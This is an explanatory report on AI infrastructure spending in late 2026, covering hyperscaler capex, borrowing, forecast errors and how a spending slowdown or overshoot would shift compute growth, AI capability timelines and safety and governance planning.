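# How an AI spending slowdown or overshoot would change AI safety and governance strategy

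## What is being spent on AI infrastructure, and what would a slowdown or an overshoot look like?

Companies build today's AI systems by running very large calculations on specialised chips in data centres. "Compute" means both the processing capacity of those chips and the amount of calculation done on them. Training produces a model, and inference is running that model afterwards, for users or for research. Both draw on much the same stock of chips. Researchers describe a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, such as 10^26 FLOP (a hundred septillion operations).

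Buying this capacity takes capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. Most of it comes from the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave are smaller specialists that rent out AI chips, often bought with debt. The frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, use their own data centres or rent from hyperscalers and neoclouds.

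Forecasts of how fast AI will improve usually assume that spending on AI infrastructure keeps growing at a projected rate. Many plans in AI safety (the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) and AI governance (the laws, institutions and company rules around those systems) assume the same. Spending could fall short of the projections, exceed them, or collapse, and any of these would change what safety researchers and regulators can do and how long they have to do it. The evidence in early December 2026 is mixed in an unusual way, because shares in AI companies have fallen far from their highs while the companies are spending more than ever.

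### Spending, borrowing and share prices in late 2026

The four big hyperscalers spent about $207 billion on AI-related capex between July and September 2026, up 83% from $113 billion in the same quarter of 2025, according to the analysts' count in Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Their guidance for the fourth quarter is another $232 billion, which would bring the year close to $750 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives the companies' own full-year figures as $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta, a total of up to $740 billion. SpaceX, which now includes the AI developer xAI, may spend a further $88 billion.

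Three of these four companies no longer generate enough cash to pay for their investment. In the third quarter, free cash flow, the cash left from operations after capital investment, was negative at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and positive only at Microsoft. Alphabet's fell from $24.5 billion a year earlier to minus $9.1 billion, Business Standard reported. The rating agency Moody's compared cash and investment at the same four companies plus Oracle and CoreWeave. The six generated $644 billion in cash after dividends in the year to June and are on course to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027*.

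Outside investors cover the gap. Alphabet plans to sell $85 billion of shares and Meta $95 billion. Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026) noted that Microsoft priced a $25 billion bond on 29 October, its first major US debt sale in nine years. By 4 November, the five largest hyperscalers (Oracle is the fifth) had sold more than $370.7 billion of bonds, about a fifth of all US investment-grade corporate bond issuance, according to LSEG data in Reuters' *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*.

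The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, counts more broadly and gets a larger total. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the Fed's finding that debt issuance tied to advanced computing had passed $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. The Fed also found that the sector's share of investment-grade issuance outside finance had risen from under 6% to about 31%. Other totals are lower, which *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) attributed to differing definitions. For example, the Fed includes bonds sold only to large institutions but leaves out some private placements. These totals are alternative estimates, so they can't be added together.

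Debt is also the smaller part of what the companies owe. The Fed counted more than $1 trillion in leases that seven large technology firms have signed but that have not begun, and more than $2 trillion in the firms' guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. These sums are undiscounted maximums, and the Fed warns against comparing them directly with debt. Still, a hyperscaler that stopped ordering new data centres in 2027 would have to pay for the ones it had promised to lease, so its spending could not fall as fast as its new orders. Those payments would be harder to bear if it had also lost customers.

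Shares have moved the other way. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, closed on 1 December about 34% below its October record, even after a rebound, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026). It lost another 7.36% in trading on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). CoreWeave fell more than 38% in the month to 23 October, while the main index of US-listed chip makers fell 14%, according to The Straits Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. The sell-off has so far erased only part of chip makers' large gain this year. On 2 December the same index stood at 9,626.80, still 35.9% higher than at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026).

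A company's share price can fall while its capex rises, because the price reflects what investors expect it to earn over many years, discounted at current interest rates, while a quarter's capex reflects orders that managers placed some time ago. The spending itself can also be a reason for investors to sell a hyperscaler's shares. Alphabet's shares fell about 12% on 29 October, their worst day since the company listed in 2004, although its cloud business was thriving. In an AFP report carried by TechCentral.ie, Christopher Low of FHN Financial pointed to weaker search advertising and poor returns on the company's AI investments.

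Suppliers are even more exposed, because their share prices already assume growth. Broadcom's shares fell sharply in June when the chip maker repeated its long-term AI revenue target instead of raising it (Investing News Network, 2026). Some other share price moves had little to do with data centres. In November, investors were also reacting to a leadership crisis at Nvidia, whose chief executive resigned and then returned, and to Democratic gains in the US midterm elections, which made tighter rules on AI and data centres more likely.

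Share prices eventually affect spending by changing the cost of raising money. A company that sells new shares after its share price falls has to give up more ownership to raise the same amount. CoreWeave has already said it will not issue ordinary bonds at current prices and will borrow against its customers' contracts instead.

### The projections that spending could miss

A slowdown or overshoot can only be measured against a dated projection. In July, UBS expected hyperscaler capex to rise 76% in 2026 to $673 billion, then 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028 (Masoni, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*, 2026). Newer forecasts, reported by the Chinese financial news site 金融界, are higher. In August, Morgan Stanley forecast that global cloud capex would reach $1.2 trillion in 2027 (金融界, *摩根士丹利预计2027年全球云计算资本支出达1.2万亿美元*, 2026). In October, the research firm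 TrendForce forecast that the combined capex of the nine largest hyperscale cloud providers could exceed $1.5 trillion that year (金融界, *2027年全球前九大超大型云端服务供应商资本支出总额有望突破1.5万亿美元*, 2026).

| Forecaster | Month (2026) | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS, in Masoni | July | Hyperscalers | $673bn | up 25%, or about $840bn |
| Morgan Stanley, in 金融界 | August | Cloud companies worldwide | about $920bn (implied) | $1.2tn, up 30% |
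| TrendForce, in 金融界 | October | Five US and four Chinese firms | over $957bn | over $1.5tn, up 60% |
| Moody's, in Key4biz | around 1 December | Five US hyperscalers and CoreWeave | over $800bn | over $1tn |

The gap between $840 billion and $1.5 trillion arises partly because the rows cover different companies and partly because the forecasts were made at different times. If the four hyperscalers reach $750 billion this year, they will finish about 11% above UBS's July figure, which would be an overshoot by that measure. Growth of 25% from that higher base would take their spending to roughly $940 billion in 2027, close to the $1 trillion that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, have projected. A forecast of slowing growth can therefore imply nearly the same spending as a trillion-dollar forecast.

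Analysts have mostly raised their spending forecasts. Morgan Stanley's August estimate was $170 billion higher than the one it made before the second-quarter results, and TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50% to 60%. The shift is larger over longer horizons. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* cited industry estimates of more than $5 trillion over five years, about half of it from outside financing. By late October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence expected the hyperscalers and neoclouds that it tracks to spend nearly $4.5 trillion in three years, according to 董 in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*. Whether flat spending in 2027 would count as a disappointment therefore depends on which forecast a planner used.

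TrendForce raised its capex projection because it expects higher prices for complete servers, more expensive components due to shortages, and prepayments to suppliers, which move spending earlier. It does not cite companies installing more chips than it had expected. Capex can therefore exceed a projection in dollars without companies adding more compute than expected. Anyone who uses spending as a proxy for AI progress has to correct for this, and the correction is probably not small at the end of 2026.

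### Slowdown, bust, overshoot and overbuilding

In a slowdown, infrastructure spending grows more slowly than projected or stops growing. This need not do much harm. HSBC expects hyperscalers' sales to grow faster than their capex in 2027, according to ANI's *Cloud Revenue Expected to Outpace Capex Growth in 2027 Says HSBC Report*, and a mild slowdown in capex would make that easier to achieve. A bust is an abrupt fall in spending, with defaults and forced sales of assets. The Bank for International Settlements, a bank for central banks, warned in June that disappointing returns could make financiers pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a protracted bust.

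An overshoot is spending above what forecasters projected, while overbuilding is adding more capacity than paying demand can support. Either can happen without the other, since customers may pay for all the extra capacity, or demand may fall short even when spending matches forecasts. But an overshoot makes overbuilding more likely, and overbuilding with borrowed money is the usual route to a bust. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed has compared the current cycle with the broadband build-out of the late 1990s and thinks the current one may soon be larger.

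The cause of a slowdown matters as much as its size, and scarce financing is currently the cause with the most evidence. Long-term US government bond yields have reached levels last seen in 2002, and the Fed has raised interest rates for the first time since 2023. Investors' orders for new Big Tech bonds fell from nearly five times the amount on offer in February to less than twice in July. In October, insurance against an Oracle default cost a record 3.25% of the insured sum per year. Investors are still buying the bonds, though, and Moody's thinks most hyperscalers can carry more debt. It expects higher borrowing costs to hurt mainly companies with less financial flexibility, so a squeeze would probably stop neoclouds and independent data-centre developers well before it stopped Microsoft.

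Demand looks strong by comparison. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.71 billion and Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46 billion. Morgan Stanley found in August that the four hyperscalers could not build fast enough to serve their customers. But it is unclear how independent those customers are. In circular financing, a chip maker or cloud company invests in a customer, which spends the money on the investor's products. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) says this makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". Nvidia has even agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell. Such a promise makes a neocloud more stable, but it also means that outsiders learn of weak demand late.

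Even with enough money and customers, AI companies can't expand without electricity and parts. According to Moody's, suppliers have already committed nearly all the memory for AI systems that they will make in 2027 and 2028, and a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia and up to ten in some European hubs. Local politics adds to the delay. New York imposed a one-year moratorium on large new data centres in July, and Empirical Research estimates that about 70% of US projects face some opposition. Moody's still expects capacity to keep growing in 2027, but with slower and more expensive construction in the United States than it had assumed.

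Lastly, developers might choose to slow down. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares fell around the world, then chip shares recovered within about a week. The call has not visibly reduced capex, and in late October the hyperscalers guided for higher capex in the fourth quarter than in the third. Slower development need not reduce capex, because a developer can hold back its most capable models and still want every chip it can get for inference.

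These causes could produce the same figure for 2027 capex and leave very different conditions for safety work:

- If lenders withdraw while customers still want compute, existing chips stay busy and the strongest companies go on building. A university group that rents compute gets no relief, and power in the industry shifts to whoever has cash.
- If demand fails, capacity stands idle and rental prices fall. The cheap chips are then open to safety researchers and to reckless developers alike.
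- Where power or memory is the limit, the money waits and spending resumes when the connection arrives. Regulators gain some time, but companies also gain a reason to build abroad or to generate their own electricity.
- If developers slow down by choice, they keep the compute. They could turn it over to safety research, and they could just as easily change their minds, which makes it important whether anyone outside can check.

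The causes also reinforce one another. Utkarsh Ahuja of Moon Pursuit Capital said in November that more expensive financing and longer approvals can cut returns "even when demand meets expectations". Lower returns then make the next lender more cautious. Planners will learn more about which kind of slowdown is under way from rental prices, bond yields and waiting times for grid connections than from total capex.

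### Why spending can halve while compute still grows

Capex is a flow, measured in dollars per year, while installed compute is a stock that accumulates from each year's purchases. People who confuse the two greatly overestimate how much a fall in spending would affect installed compute. A small example with made-up numbers shows why.

The stock of AI compute can keep growing even when spending falls sharply. For example, if the industry adds 1 unit of compute in the first year, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, it holds 7 units. If spending then halves in the fourth year, but each dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute as the year before, the industry adds 4 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 2.8 units and the stock grows by 40%, to 9.8. If additions had doubled again instead, the industry would have added 8 units and the stock would have grown by 114%. In general, the growth of the stock is *a* × *s* × *p*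 / *K*, where *a* is last year's addition, *s* is this year's spending as a multiple of last year's, *p* is the improvement in compute per dollar and *K* is the existing stock.

| Spending in year four (illustrative) | Units added | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 2.8 | 40% |
| Stays flat | 5.6 | 80% |
| Rises 25% | 7.0 | 100% |
| Rises 43% (the trend) | 8.0 | 114% |
| Rises 60% | 9.0 | 128% |

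The example ignores chips that break or that owners switch off because they cost too much to run. If the one unit from the first year were retired in the fourth, the stock would grow 26% that year instead of 40%. The improvement of 1.4 is also an assumption, and the rising server prices TrendForce describes would tend to lower it. With no improvement, the halved budget buys 2 units and the stock grows 29%. In each of these cases, the stock still grows during the bad year.

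The gap between the compute stock and its trend widens each year. After one year at half the budget, the industry has 9.8 units instead of 15. If spending stays at that level for a second year and compute per dollar again improves by a factor of 1.4, the stock grows another 40%, to 13.7 units, compared with 31 on trend.

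## How much would slower spending delay AI capabilities?

When investment slows, the stock of compute falls behind its trend, and AI systems improve more slowly than they would have. The size of the delay depends on how much AI progress relies on compute, and on whether AI systems will soon do enough AI research to make up for the missing compute. One detailed estimate puts some milestones four to seven years later than the old trend implied. It assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more compute, an assumption other researchers dispute.

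### The lag from spending to capability

The chips that AI spending buys must be installed in a working data centre before developers can use them for training runs and for experiments that lead to better algorithms. A spending cut affects capabilities through the same steps, so its effect is delayed.

*Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that larger chip orders take longer to arrive.

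| What the developer needs | Compute investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A data centre | about $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | about $300 billion | 4–5 years |

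Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to lead times. Investors add further delay because they want to see returns from one round of building before they pay for the next. Extrapolating OpenAI's past growth gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expects lead times to push that back to around 2035. So the growth of compute would probably slow somewhat even if nobody lost confidence in AI.

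Long lead times also postpone the effect of a cut, because data centres ordered earlier keep coming online. A large training run then takes months more. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020, and runs much longer than a year are unlikely. Developers are therefore running out of room to train bigger models on the same chips by extending runs.

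Developers can also move chips from experiments to training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Such a developer could double the compute for its final training run without new chips by cutting its experiments by a ninth. Epoch AI thought such shifts could keep training compute growing fivefold a year for another year or two after total compute slowed. With all these lags, a cut in orders would probably take one to three years to show clearly in new models.

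### From compute growth to capability growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) projects AI capability from a given path for compute. It measures capability by time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, the time horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute used for research and development also grew exponentially over those years.

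Their model has two equations. The first is

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The product *A* × *C* is effective compute, and *F* can be any smooth function. The second describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the compute used for experiments, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The equation has no term for researchers, on the assumption that experiments limit progress however many people or AI systems are available to design them.

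The result follows in three steps, with *g* standing for a growth rate:

1. Dividing the second equation by *A* shows that efficiency grows in proportion to *E*^λ / *A*^β. That growth is steady only if *A*^β rises as fast as *E*^λ, so *g*(*A*) settles at (λ/β) × *g*(*E*). At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes a matter of months.
2. Let γ be the percentage by which the time horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The first equation then gives *g*(*Y*) = γ × [*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)], which equals γ × [*g*(*C*) + (λ/β) × *g*(*E*)].
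3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of total compute, both grow at the same rate *g*, and *g*(*Y*) = γ × (1 + λ/β) × *g*.

Time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving one means taking the square root of the yearly multiple. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and half that rate is about 1.6-fold a year. In the earlier hypothetical example, where spending halves and stays there, the compute stock grows 40% a year instead of 114%. That is 44% of the old logarithmic rate, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double about every 16 months.

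The paper tests whether γ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share their algorithms and differ mainly in compute, so γ is the slope of a line plotting their time horizons against compute on logarithmic axes. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation within them, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. This is decent evidence that γ is constant, but the data are thin. The Qwen time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores, the Llama ones were measured less carefully than METR usually measures them, and the line flattened a little for the largest models.

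### The projected delays

To project OpenAI's compute, Whitfill and colleagues used the company's own spending forecasts to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that spending keeps growing at its 2029–2030 rate after that, and that a dollar buys more compute each year, as it did from 2018 to 2025. On this path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterward.

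With slower spending, AI systems would reach a 50% success rate on one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. They would reach 80% on the same tasks seven years later than if the trend continued. For one-week tasks at 50% success, the delay would be only about two years.

Slower growth delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens at the slower rate. Suppose growth falls to a fraction *r* of its old rate, and a milestone was due *d* years after the slowdown begins. It will then take *d*/*r* years, a delay of *d* × (1/*r* − 1). If growth halves, a milestone due after one year comes one year late, and one due after four years comes four years late. Milestones that require longer tasks or higher reliability come later, so they are delayed more. By the same formula, a four-year delay to a milestone due within about two years of the slowdown requires growth to fall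 to a third of its old rate or less, so OpenAI's projection implies a sharp slowdown.

If human researchers also contribute to better algorithms and their numbers keep rising, halving compute growth cuts time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The flattening among the largest models has a much bigger effect. When γ declines in line with it, the delay to one-week tasks rises from two years to seven. If extra compute already improves models less than it used to, the main estimates understate the delay.

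Their dates also start from a trend that models appear to have exceeded. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, gives a 50% time horizon of 2.5 hours in 2025. Doubling every seven months would have raised that to about six hours by spring 2026. Cunningham and colleagues note that in April, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers on problems the researchers had 40 hours to work on. At face value, that puts the model more than a year and a half ahead of the trend. The true lead is probably smaller, because Anthropic's comparison covered optimisation problems, where models are unusually strong, and is not a METR measurement.

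When models are ahead of the trend, halving compute growth still halves the growth of the time horizon. But every date comes earlier, and the delay for any particular task is shorter because models make more of the necessary progress before the slowdown starts. At half the old growth, each year of head start removes a year of delay. Models might even be able to do one-month tasks before a slowdown in 2028, though a slowdown in 2027 could still delay this. Longer tasks would then face the delays that the paper gives for one-month tasks.

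A persistently faster trend would be harder to reconcile with the model. If time horizons grow faster but compute does not, something else must be causing the speedup, and AI systems that do AI research are an obvious candidate.

### Can algorithms keep improving without more compute?

Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce investment in larger models if revenue disappoints. The largest training runs already cost about $500 million in compute alone, and the next generation could cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Without continued investment, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would slow substantially, and progress would depend more on algorithms. Their report also treats four OECD scenarios as plausible. In one, AI capabilities barely change by 2030, and a large drop in investment is among the possible causes.

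If the compute-slowdown model is right, better algorithms would be a poor substitute for investment, because algorithmic progress slows when researchers can run fewer experiments. The opposite view is that AI could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms, become better at AI research as a result, and so accelerate progress without more chips.

Compute may limit AI progress because developers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. Beyond some point, adding researchers, whether human or AI, only makes the wait for chips longer. Each improvement also tends to need more experiments than the last, because developers find the easy ideas first.

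The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) applies it to research compute and researchers' labour. If σ is above 1, an intelligence explosion requires only that research effort pay off faster than ideas get harder to find, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If σ is below 1, compute caps progress, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could set it off, which they find fairly implausible.

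They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by measuring how much more compute per employee a company used as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. When they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the newest models, σ was about zero, which means that extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. The results differ because compute has become cheaper, while models have grown so fast that a full-scale experiment has become more expensive.

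Neither estimate deserves much weight. The paper had no direct figures for research compute, so it used a third of training compute for every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in 2024 that implies about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs. The error would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the ratio over the decade could badly distort the result for full-scale experiments.

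In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he calls a rough research note, Tom Davidson argues that compute would not tightly limit software progress. Sceptics use estimates for US manufacturing that put σ at about 0.7. If the same held for AI research, and labour and compute mattered equally, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make algorithms improve only about six times faster on today's chips. Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten times is implausible because those researchers could design better experiments, run them at smaller scale, stop failures early and optimise every layer of the software.

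Davidson also doubts that factory data can settle the question. The data cover modest changes in the ratio of workers to machines, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by many orders of magnitude. They also measure only the effect of adding workers, while AI researchers could become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a developer could run more experiments on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the scale of the newest models count. Davidson answers that the world can run fewer such experiments than it could a decade ago, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute limit, but little evidence of what would happen if total compute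 stopped growing.

Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defines it as at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. At recent rates of growth in compute and efficiency, that would be between four and five years of progress. The odds are higher for a lower threshold. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. The model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) covers when AI labour can replace human researchers, but it leaves out limits on training and experimental compute, so it can't be used to rebut sceptics' arguments about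 compute bottlenecks.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure how close AI development is to accelerating by itself. In their model, progress accelerates without more compute or more people if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- **The return to research**, or how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort. They set it at 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
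- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** Raising efficiency 2.7-fold adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- **The effect of capability on research**, or how much one more point on that index raises effective research effort. They had almost no direct evidence for this.

The unknown quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. For comparison, Anthropic's engineers said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, which comes to 9% per point when spread over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025. The authors think the engineers overestimated the benefit. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point.

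The threshold is also uncertain. The paper lists one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that figure doubles the estimated return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% from Anthropic's engineers. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends on which published estimates one uses.

AI capabilities are also having a growing effect on research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write whole files. Cunningham and colleagues add that Mythos Preview beat human researchers on 64% of research decisions in April, compared with 50% for models released in 2025. METR's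 *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) calls its calibration "very loose" and says it cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote it, also co-wrote the compute-slowdown paper and the study of substitution.

A downturn would first weaken a different feedback loop, in which more capable AI attracts more money, which buys more compute, which makes AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, pay for most of AI developers' spending. If those investors withdrew, this loop would weaken immediately, even while AI systems kept improving their own algorithms.

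### How long a delay to expect

The length of a delay depends on the milestone and on how far compute growth falls. The formula derived above gives these illustrative delays:

| Compute growth after the slowdown | Milestone due after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three quarters of the old rate | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| Half | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years |
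| A third | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years |

The delay begins when growth in research compute slows, which may be a year or more after companies cut their orders. Models would keep improving during the slowdown. At half the previous growth rate, a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14. Falling returns to compute would lengthen the delays, and a growing research workforce would shorten them slightly. For other spending paths, Whitfill and colleagues provide a web tool that converts any compute projection into dates.

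All of these estimates depend on compute continuing to limit algorithmic progress. Suppose AI systems were due to automate AI research two years after the slowdown begins, and that progress would then accelerate without more chips. Halving compute growth would still delay that automation by two years, because the systems would first have to become capable enough. The chip shortfall would add little delay after that, so much later milestones would also slip by about two years instead of four or more. If AI systems automated the research before the slowdown affected developers' own chip supply, there might be no delay.

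## What would spending above projections demand of safety work and regulators?

Hyperscalers have spent more than analysts first expected every year since 2024. If that continues, safety teams and regulators will face more capable models, more copies of them and more data centres than they prepared for. How much more depends on how much compute the extra money buys, and in 2026 much of that money has gone to higher prices.

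### How far past forecasts fell short

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, Wall Street analysts' estimates implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% over the year, but it grew by more than 50% both times, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta also underestimated their own spending. The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) reported their first plans for 2025, and Angelo's *Big Tech’s $630 billion AI spree now rivals Sweden’s economy, unsettling investors* (2026) reported those for 2026. All five forecasts in the table were too low.

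| Who forecast, and when | Year | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts, start of 2024 | 2024 | about $181bn (implied) | $246bn | 36% |
| Analysts, start of 2025 | 2025 | about $295bn (implied) | $410bn | 39% |
| The four companies, February 2025 | 2025 | over $320bn | $410bn | up to 28% |
| Analysts, December 2025 | 2026 | $527bn | up to $740bn | up to 40% |
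| The four companies, February 2026 | 2026 | about $630bn | up to $740bn | up to 17% |

The implied forecasts apply 20% growth to what the four companies spent the year before. The 2025 outcome comes from Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). For 2026, the table uses the companies' late-October guidance, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported it, so the two errors for that year could still change. The analysts' December figure may cover more than four companies, which would make their error larger.

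Forecasts made further ahead were worse. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, August 2026) compared analysts' first estimates of fiscal 2027 capex at five hyperscalers with their latest ones. The estimates had risen by an average of 183%, compared with 33% over the past decade. Alphabet's had risen from $82 billion to $301 billion. A planner who relied on the first estimates would have prepared for roughly a third of the spending analysts now expect.

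A simple trend line predicted spending much better. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found growth of about 70% a year since early 2023. It extended that trend to project $770 billion for the same five companies in 2026, more than the companies or analysts projected at the time. Barron's figures imply about $799 billion, 4% higher. For the first quarter, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compared a projection of $155.1 billion with actual spending of $156.1 billion. So most of the overshoot relative to analysts' forecasts was the old trend continuing, and AI forecasts that extrapolate the trend already include it. But a trend line can't predict when the trend will end.

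Individual companies sometimes spend less than expected. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026, when analysts had expected $51 billion (The Straits Times, *Microsoft beats expectations fuelled by Azure cloud business*, 2026) and the company had told investors to expect more than $50 billion (Martin, *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending*, 2026). A year earlier it had spent $34.9 billion, more than the $30 billion it predicted (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Accounting changes can also look like changes in investment. CFO Dive reported that Microsoft lowered its 2026 plan from $190 billion to about $175 billion because it would class more data-centre leases as operating leases, which its capex figure excludes.

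Analysts now expect hyperscalers' capital spending to reach about $1.1 trillion in 2027, according to Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. If they underestimate it as badly as they did in the past three years, it will reach about $1.5 trillion. That would be harder to achieve than earlier overshoots, since most of the big spenders now depend on outside investors for the extra money.

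### How much compute the extra money buys

Growth in spending is growth in price multiplied by growth in quantity. Microsoft's plan from April 2026 shows the split. The company intended to spend $190 billion, 61% more than the year before, and attributed about $25 billion of that to higher prices for memory and other components, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. Spending the year before was therefore about $118 billion, and at the old prices the new purchases would have cost $165 billion:

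- Price: 190 / 165 = 1.15, a rise of 15%.
- Quantity: 165 / 118 = 1.40, a rise of 40%.
- Spending: 1.15 × 1.40 = 1.61, a rise of 61%.

Analysts had expected Microsoft to spend $154.6 billion. If their forecasts made no allowance for higher component prices, those prices account for $25 billion of the $35 billion surprise, and Microsoft was buying only slightly more equipment and buildings than analysts expected.

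Price could matter even more in 2027. TrendForce expects memory to take 47% of large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capex rises by half, according to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026). On those figures, every $100 of capex in 2026 would become $150 in 2027, and the part spent on memory would rise from $47 to $102. Spending on memory would more than double, but suppliers expect to ship only 27% more of the main kinds used in AI servers. Spending on everything else would fall by 9%, from $53 to $48. The 68% share may be too high, because it leaves very little for processors, buildings and power, but the price rises behind it are real. TrendForce put the increase in contract prices for server memory at about 270% in 2026.

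Nvidia's sales are less clear evidence for the same conclusion. According to *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026), the company received 26.8 cents of every dollar that the five largest cloud operators spent in the June quarter, down from 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Some of the difference has probably gone to more expensive memory, and some has gone to chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, which add compute just as Nvidia's do.

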